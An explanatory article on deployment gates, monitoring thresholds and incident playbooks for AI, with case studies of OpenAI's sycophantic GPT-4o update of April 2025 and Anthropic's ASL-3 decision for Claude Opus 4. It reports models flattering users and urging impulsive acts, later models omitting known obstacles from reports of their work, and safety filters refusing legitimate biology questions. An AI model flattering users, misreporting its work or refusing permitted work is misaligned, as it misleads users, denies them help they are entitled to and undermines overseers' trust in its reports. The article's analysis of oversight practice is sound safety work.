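# Deployment gates, monitoring thresholds and incident response playbooks for AI systems

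## What gates, thresholds and playbooks are, and where they come from

Organisations use deployment gates, monitoring thresholds and incident response playbooks to decide what an AI system may do and how people respond when it goes wrong. A deployment gate is a decision point that a system must pass, on stated evidence, before the organisation releases it or gives it wider access. A monitoring threshold is the level of a measured signal that triggers an intervention in a running system. Software can flag or block an action, stop the system, or pass the matter to a person. An incident response playbook is a document, prepared in advance, that sets out who does what in one kind of incident. An AI incident is an event in which a system causes harm or does something its operator did not allow.

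Gates, monitoring and incident response form a loop. The people deciding at the gate use limited evidence, mostly test results, to predict that the system will behave acceptably in use. Monitoring checks that prediction against the system's real behaviour. If the prediction is wrong, the team responds to limit the damage, then writes a post-incident review of what happened and why. The review gives the team grounds to change the tests at the gate. Without monitoring, nobody would learn that the gate was too lenient. If the team had no prepared response, people who received an alert would know that harm was under way but have no plan for limiting it.

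Operators use these controls to adjust a system's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person approving each step. A chatbot that drafts replies for an employee to send has little autonomy. An agent, an AI system that acts through other software, has much more if it can send the reply and pay out the refund by itself. An operator can raise autonomy for one kind of action while keeping it low for another.

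### A customer-service agent in the loop

Suppose a retailer that handles 20,000 customer conversations a day wants an AI agent to answer messages and grant refunds of up to $50 on its own. Before release, staff run the agent on 300 test conversations. To pass the gate, the agent must handle at least 285 of them correctly and grant no refund that the shop's rules forbid. It handles 291 correctly and grants no forbidden refunds, so it passes.

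An agent could pass this test and still grant many forbidden refunds. If it granted one in 1% of conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance of granting none in 300 (0.99 to the power of 300). The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but at 20,000 conversations a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 200 forbidden refunds a day. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones, which the retailer cannot fully check before release.

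So the retailer gives the agent 5% of conversations at first, or 1,000 a day, and leaves the rest to its staff. Staff grant a refund in about 4 out of 100 conversations. The retailer sets the agent's monitoring threshold at 8 in 100, measured over the latest 500 conversations, and for two weeks there are no alerts. Then someone adds a holiday returns policy to the agent's prompt, its standing instructions. The agent's refund rate rises to 11 in 100, and the engineer on duty gets an alert.

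The first step in her playbook is containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading, even before anyone knows the cause. She switches off the agent's refund tool, so people handle refund requests while the agent keeps answering questions. The next step is a rollback, a return to an earlier version that is known to work, in this case last week's prompt. In a later review, the team finds that the agent had read the new passage as covering every late parcel, that the test set had no conversations about holiday gifts, and that prompt edits had never had to pass the gate because the retailer applied it only to new models. The team adds 40 gift conversations to the test and requires every prompt edit to pass it, with a named owner and a date for each change. It then runs a corrected prompt through the 340 conversations and starts it again at 5%.

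The threshold of 8 in that story was a choice. At 5 in 100, ordinary variation alone would have pushed about 15% of the 500-conversation counts to the threshold. An alert on harmless behaviour is a false positive. At 15 in 100, the holiday fault would have raised no alert. Harmful behaviour that raises no alert is a false negative. Moving a threshold trades one error for the other. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on gradual rollouts, describes the same trade-off and warns that operators start to ignore a check or switch it off when it is too noisy. This problem gets worse as the harmful behaviour gets rarer, because a larger share of the alerts is then false.

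### Staged release and the error budget

A staged release opens a system to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Software engineers call this canarying, after the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas. Google explains that some defects will get through testing because test environments never match real use exactly and tests do not cover every situation. If a new version fails 20% of requests, sending it only 5% of traffic keeps the overall error rate at 1% instead of 20%. Engineers compare the new version with the old one while both are running, which helps them tell a defect from a disturbance that affects both. If the error rates differ too much, they pause the rollout and roll it back.

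An error budget is a numerical limit on how much of this risk a team may take. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains the idea. The product's managers first set a service level objective, such as "the service works 99.9% of the time". The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. Over 30 days, that permits 43.2 minutes of failure, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. A service spread over the world is nearly always up somewhere, so counting failed requests makes more sense than counting minutes. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) gives the example of an online game that receives a million requests in four weeks, for which a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors.

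A team with budget left may release faster because its target already allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Product developers are rewarded for new features and reliability engineers for stability, and these goals conflict because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, by Thurgood's estimate. A team could avoid most failures by releasing nothing, but Google argues that users hardly notice reliability beyond a certain point, because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. A team that has used 5 minutes by the middle of the month can take more risks with its next releases, while one that has used 40 will want more testing. Its own developers will ask for that testing, since exceeding the budget stops their launches. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that exceeds its budget must halt every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within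 its target. The team must also write a review of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget.

Staged release lets a team release faster within the same budget, because each defect uses less of it. A defect that makes 20% of all requests fail for half an hour uses as much of the budget as 6 minutes of complete outage. If the release reaches only 5% of evenly spread traffic, the same defect uses 18 seconds. A budget of 43.2 minutes therefore covers 7 such defects at full release and 144 at 5%.

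Google concedes that the idea works only where reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. The failures must also be of a kind that can be added up. Google gives the example of an app for storing contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the service runs, but if one user's private contacts appear on another user's screen, they would be right to take the whole service down. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which states the principle that 100% is the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, also exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. The retailer can therefore budget for clumsy answers, but it can't sensibly budget for leaked addresses.

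For the most serious harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, AI developers use a different kind of gate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes it as an "if-then" structure with two steps. A developer first tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. These safeguards are measures such as filters, access limits or tighter security that make harm less likely or less severe. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must then judge whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further.

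That second judgement is not based on an error budget. Nuclear engineers can start from historical rates of component failure, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers rely on limited evidence and mostly on qualitative estimates. Developers also disagree about which baseline to measure risk against. A developer that uses a fixed standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. Counting only the risk a model adds to what is already available avoids this problem, but if every developer does this, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise.

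### The response cycle from computer security

The response half of the loop comes from computer security, where the standard American reference is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its second revision (2012) described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons fed back into preparation. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (April 2025) replaced this cycle in the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that it suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two, but that incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months.

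The new model has six functions, which NIST took from its general framework for cybersecurity. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which an organisation does continuously as part of managing risk. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Improvement links the two groups and draws on lessons from all six functions. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to share a lesson as soon as they identify it, whereas the old circular model left this to a formal stage at the end. At the retailer, if the engineer who finds that prompt edits bypass the gate waits for the final review before telling anyone, a colleague may make the same mistake in the same week.

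The 2012 edition was a guide to handling incidents. The revision also leaves out the details of how to respond, which Nelson and colleagues say change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed publication. They recommend instead that each organisation write down its procedures for the most common incidents, and they mention playbooks as a format that makes such procedures easier to use. They also want each organisation's policy to state in advance who has the authority to disconnect or shut down a system.

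The definition of an incident inherited from computer security fits AI badly. NIST uses a definition from federal law, under which an incident is an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security or acceptable-use policy. Every example Nelson and colleagues list involves an attacker, but the retailer's agent had permission to pay refunds, and nobody attacked it. In a post on AI incidents, Microsoft warns that harms such as dangerous instructions, or content aimed at particular groups, do not fit the traditional categories. It says that without new categories, responders will file such events under "other" and lose track of them. Severity is also harder to grade, since a wrong answer about medicine matters more than the same kind of error in a quiz.

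### What differs with AI

A security team investigating an ordinary software fault can replay the input to reproduce the fault, correct the code, and replay the input again to confirm the repair. Microsoft points out that AI undermines each of these steps. A prompt that produced a harmful answer may produce a harmless one when replayed. The cause may lie in a combination of training data, instructions, retrieved documents and the user's words rather than in a faulty line of code. AI systems also respond so quickly that a gap in a filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer reads the first.

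Because AI systems vary between runs, one clean retest doesn't prove that a fault has been fixed. A fault that appears in one run out of 50 will be absent from a single retest 98% of the time even if the team has repaired nothing, and it takes 149 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of such luck below 5%. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after each fix, with continued testing under varied conditions. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte consultants, advises investigators to reconstruct events from logs of prompts, outputs and tool calls, because running the system again may not reproduce what it did. Those logs contain personal data, so before an incident an operator has to decide how to balance privacy against keeping enough evidence to investigate.

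Having no single defect to fix also affects the repair. A change to a prompt, a filter or the model itself can alter behaviour in areas that seem unrelated, so Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to rerun a standing set of tests after every fix and deploy it only if it passes. They also want teams to use each incident to update the monitoring rules and design the next round of adversarial tests.

Speed makes containment more urgent than diagnosis. Microsoft blocks known bad inputs or restricts access within the first hour, extends those measures to related cases over the next 24 hours, and only then repairs the source, which may take much longer. Switching everything off is the simplest form of containment but is often expensive, so Meghnagi and colleagues advise operators to prepare graduated steps, such as withdrawing one tool from an agent within minutes while the rest of the service runs.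 The retailer's engineer could withdraw the refund tool alone because someone had built it with its own switch.

### More trust, or only more delay

Advocates of these controls argue that good ones let an operator trust a system with more. Their best precedent is the error budget, because a team that measures its failures and can undo them has a reason to move faster. By this argument, after some months of clean monitoring and one incident that it caught early, the retailer would have better grounds for raising the refund limit to $100 than it had for $50.

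Sceptics argue that controls mainly slow work down or give false assurance, and they have data for the first claim. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers hurt delivery performance. The researchers also found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. As an explanation, they suggest that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. Adding more approvals after a failure then tends to make the problem worse.

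These findings count against the boards more than against gates in general. DORA recommends replacing the boards with review by colleagues, automated tests and close monitoring, plus extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. The retailer's test set is a control of this kind. The findings also don't carry over easily to every AI release, because they concern software changes, most of which a team can reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies, so a slow outside review may be worth the delay even if it rarely finds a problem.

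The charge that controls give false assurance is harder to settle with figures, because a control that has stopped nothing looks the same whether the system is safe or the control is weak. The retailer's gate was working on the day of the holiday edit, but it did not apply to that edit. A playbook that nobody has rehearsed gives false assurance too. A real case supports the optimists if the operator gave a system more freedom because a control had worked. It supports the sceptics if the control took time without catching anything, or if people relied on a pass that gave them little information. A gate that lets a faulty system through does not settle the question by itself, since monitoring may still catch the fault while it is small.

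## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy, so OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI explained a week after the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public account of the episode.

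The retailer's refund agent went wrong after a prompt edit bypassed the gate, but OpenAI's update passed a much more thorough gate.

### Four kinds of test

To build an update like this one, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training process separately and combined the promising ones in a single model. It then ran four kinds of test on the combined model.

| Test | What it examined | Result for the April update |
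|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent a long time talking to it | Concern about tone and style; some testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
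| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who had the new version | Users seemed to like it |

Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning a bad result could stop a launch. It also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those results mostly to track progress.

The only warning came from expert testers. OpenAI used their sessions, which staff called "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. The testers did not specifically report sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of them felt a vague unease, and OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well and that users liked. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

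### Why the good results meant so little

Nothing in the deployment gate measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a release test. The good offline scores were therefore no evidence that the model was not sycophantic. Sceptics of deployment gates are referring to this kind of result when they say that gates give false assurance.

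The user trial was misleading because it favoured sycophancy. OpenAI's training method explains why. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

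Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Both signals score each answer as before, so a team that checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

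OpenAI then judged the finished model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an A/B test. Because the company had trained the model to win approval, these ratings were hardly independent evidence of its quality, and a larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Later research suggests that asking users has this problem in general. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of 11 models including ChatGPT. When people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than a human would. The study's 2,400 participants nevertheless preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced they were right. Usage figures may be misleading in the same way. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had concealed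 features that make ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people on the platform. If flattery does keep people there, a gate that counts usage as success will favor more flattering models.

Ratings also come too early. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can rate an answer within seconds, but someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may not know for months whether the advice was good.

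An average rating can also hide a split among users. Romero (2025) guessed in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells* that most people accept flattery if it isn't too obvious, while an influential minority wants a chatbot to challenge them. If he is right, a version that pleases 70% of users and repels 30% will easily win an A/B test.

Approval is still worth measuring because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A fall in approval is therefore a good reason to hold back a release, though a rise is only a weak reason to go ahead.

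### From the first complaints to the rollback

According to Romero, users had already been reporting growing flattery for about ten days when the update came out, and complaints then rose steeply. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent the next two days monitoring early use, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. OpenAI mentions no monitoring threshold in its account, so staff seem to have relied on judgement here too.

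Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, as a quick containment measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that a system prompt has less effect on a model's answers than further training does. On Monday staff began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. Everyone was back on the old model about five days after the first users got the new one.

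A slower staged release would not have helped much if OpenAI had monitored the same metrics, since the results of the small trial had already favoured the update. Public complaints revealed a problem that had not shown up in the ratings. OpenAI also made the change harder for users to recognise, because it did not proactively announce an update it expected to be subtle and included too little detail in the release notes.

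The rollback restored an earlier model that was also sycophantic, though less so. In 2025, before GPT-5 was available, OpenAI's rival Anthropic tested models from both companies and found that all except OpenAI's o3 were sycophantic to some degree. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. It cautions that the reported links between long conversations and serious harm do not by themselves show that the chatbot caused the harm.

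OpenAI published a short account on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second account explained the gate, the decision and the likely cause in unusual detail. Its one weakness as a post-incident review was that it named no owners or deadlines for the promised changes.

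### The promises and the later system cards

Most importantly, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking it. It also promised to block a release because of approximate measures or qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even when the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease in April could have been enough to block the update.

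OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to the gate and to give hands-on testing more weight. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before its release. The company said it would improve its offline tests and user trials, check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

Within months, OpenAI was publishing results from sycophancy tests. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5, where lower is better. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If training and testing use the same scoring method, a model may learn to score well while remaining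 somewhat sycophantic, much as the April model learned to please users. The card's section on sycophancy also doesn't specify a score that would have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.

Outside researchers have also found improvement, which makes it less likely that the progress is limited to OpenAI's own scores. According to Digital Trends, a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

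OpenAI then extended its tests to related problems. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a new test set for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT and an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated long conversations in which an imaginary user reacts to the model's answers, since dependence may develop only over many exchanges. Astra also had to pass an alignment test, which checks roughly whether it behaves as intended, before OpenAI staff could use it widely. OpenAI added this gate because of the model's hacking ability and autonomy, so it is weak evidence about whether an unpleasant personality would stop a launch.

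The cards for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, are better evidence on that point. OpenAI says they include tests of whether models mislead users or break Model Spec principles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out known obstacles is at least a lapse in reliability, and arguably deception, and both were on the 2025 list of possible grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI may have formally considered the problem, as it had promised to, but it released both models, so a measured decline in behaviour evidently does not stop a launch automatically.

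ChatGPT's flattery has not disappeared. Tom's Guide reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans to reduce "excessively flattering" language, three weeks after releasing the model to those users. Either the tests had missed this milder flattery or OpenAI had not thought it serious enough to delay the release.

Outsiders can see that OpenAI has added tests, but they can't tell from its system cards whether anyone has used the promised veto. OpenAI publishes the cards for models that it releases, so if testers' doubts stopped a model altogether, there would normally be no card to record it.

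### A veto without a number

If a model fails a written test, its developers can read the prompts and answers and dispute the result, but they have much less to go on when a colleague feels that something is off. OpenAI says that spot checks involve "judgment and taste", and people's impressions of the same product differ. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found ChatGPT's users still divided in September 2026 over whether it flattered them. In an informal test, the journalist suggested that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT agreed "with part of that". When the journalist told it in a fresh conversation that social media had made people lonelier, it began with "Broadly, yes". Readers could disagree about whether these answers were flattery or a fair summary of the evidence.

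Hindsight also makes the April warning look more reliable than it may have been. OpenAI's account does not show how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose 10 updates in 100 have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 harmless ones. Only 8 of their 35 warnings (23%) would then be right, and an automatic veto would block about three good updates for every bad one.

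The argument for listening to testers anyway is that tests for new faults are often added late. OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its gate only after April, and a test set for emotional reliance only after GPT-5 was in use. In July 2026 it disclosed that a model in limited internal use had behaved in unwanted ways that its "existing deployment evaluations had not captured" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* on OpenAI's alignment blog, argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. That also limits what a few expert testers can find. But a gate based only on scores will miss any fault that nobody has thought to measure, and in April the testers noticed something that the scores did not show.

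Even under a rule that only quantitative results count, the April decision would have depended on judgment. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether users' approval was good evidence, and they decided wrongly.

With the invented figures above, a warning from testers is right 23% of the time. That is poor grounds for abandoning an update, but it is more than double the original 10% risk, which is enough to justify a delay. Testers could use that time to collect the conversations that troubled them. Colleagues could then compare answers from the old and new models without knowing which was which, and write a test for any difference they found. A delay in April would have done OpenAI little harm, since the company expected users to find the update fairly subtle.

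## Anthropic's capability thresholds, from Claude Opus 4 to the policy of 2026

OpenAI learned from users that its model was sycophantic. A developer worried that its model could help someone build a biological weapon can't wait for evidence from users. It has to decide beforehand which ability would be too dangerous, how to test for it, and what to do if the test finds it. Anthropic first published its answers in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy, and by July 2026 it had revised them eight times.

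### How Anthropic writes a threshold

A capability threshold starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might misuse a model and what they would need from it. In Anthropic's main scenario of 2025, the attacker has a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. Because building a weapon takes many steps that require knowledge and skill and often fail, Anthropic assumed the attacker would need weeks or months of advice, spread over dozens of questions. It worked this out with biosecurity specialists and keeps the details secret to avoid encouraging anyone.

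Anthropic uses the scenario to decide which ability to worry about. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with that background to obtain or make, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measures this help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, Claude does not look safer when a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

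Nobody can test this ability directly, so Anthropic uses indirect tests such as exam questions, planning exercises and long design tasks on a computer. Most of these are rule-out tests, which a dangerous model ought to do well on, so a poor score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. A good score doesn't show that the model has crossed it. For that, Anthropic needs harder rule-in tests, which usually involve human volunteers and are much more difficult to run.

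Proxy tests can mislead, and a model may improve between one round of tests and the next, so a threshold also needs a margin for error. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of danger. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. By 2025 it was using a gap between two scores as the margin instead. On a set of virology tasks, for example, a score below 50% cleared a model, a score above 80% counted as a sign that it had reached the threshold, and a score in between called for more testing.

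Finally, the policy states which safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was its baseline in early 2025. ASL-3 adds filters that block a narrow range of content about biological weapons, with exemptions for organisations Anthropic has vetted. It also adds stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, such as requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions.

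### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before any model needed them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell well short of the threshold but showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to apply the stronger safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, came out on 22 May 2025. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons.

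The most direct test was a planning trial, which Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 hired participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift, the ratio of each score to the control group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical mistakes.

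Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible with groups this small. Both averages had a spread of 13 points either way, and if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.9.

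No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means the difference between the two groups' averages. The trial could therefore have cleared a model or left its status open, but it could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous.

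Anthropic also ran several other tests for the same threshold:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant extra risk | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% clears the model, above 80% counts as a rule-in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for human experts | Above the cut-off |
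| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Conversations with biosecurity specialists | No number, a written judgement | Substantially more risk at some stages, but still critical errors |

These results conflict, and some are very weak evidence. Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had already beaten the experts on the image questions, so it was no longer informative when another model did the same. Opus 4 scored slightly below its predecessors on the biological weapons questions, but Anthropic did not trust the grading. The clearest warnings were the 83% on one virology task and the specialists' report.

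Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it never found that it had. A month earlier, OpenAI had gone ahead with an unchanged release despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic's choice was easier because its safeguards were ready, so it could release the model and still act as if the worrying results were right. This is some evidence for the optimists' view of gates, since Anthropic's trust in its safeguards led it to give the public a model whose danger it could not rule out.

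Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also amended a footnote in the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from that month, points out that such policies are voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI systems.

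### The cost in refused questions

Filters for biological weapons content sometimes block students, doctors and researchers with legitimate questions. Anthropic called such false positives inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5% when engineers retrained a filter to close a newly found gap.

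Most users don't ask such questions, so their refusal rate would be far lower. The burden falls mainly on people who work in biology, which is also the field where Anthropic hopes AI will do good. Anthropic thought training the filter on more examples of harmless advanced biology could reduce the errors. It also exempts some vetted users, but only those in organisations with an established relationship with the company, so the exemption is of little use to a student working alone.

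### What happened in a real laboratory

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Anthropic had conceded that a written plan is a much weaker guide than a real attempt, which also requires materials, persistence and practical skill. Other developers had published even less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it examined, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

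Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

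Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers recorded. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them.

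Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Even the top of that range is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Anthropic's ratio compares marks for a plan rather than the chance of completing practical work, but the comparison suggests that the planning trial overstated how much Opus 4 would help a beginner in the lab.

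The result does not show that the help was negligible. Success rates were far lower than the roughly 19% and 40% that Hong and colleagues had planned for, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of the trial's funders, although funders had no authority over the design.

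ASL-3 was a sound precaution on the evidence available in May 2025. Opus 4 may not have needed it, but the laboratory results appeared nine months after Anthropic had to decide. Such trials are too slow to gate a particular model, but they can help show whether the quicker tests are reliable. If a developer learned that its planning trial exaggerates by some factor, it could correct the cut-off for later models.

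Anthropic had left open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it, but by 2026 its policy was to maintain or improve ASL-3 protections.

### The rewrite of February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

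Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. The danger to society depends on what every leading developer does, so if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

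Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, retains a narrower commitment to delay. It covers, among other cases, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

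Version 3.0 relies on arguments instead of the fixed levels. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic makes its own case in a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. In the report, it estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place and explains why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

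Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review.

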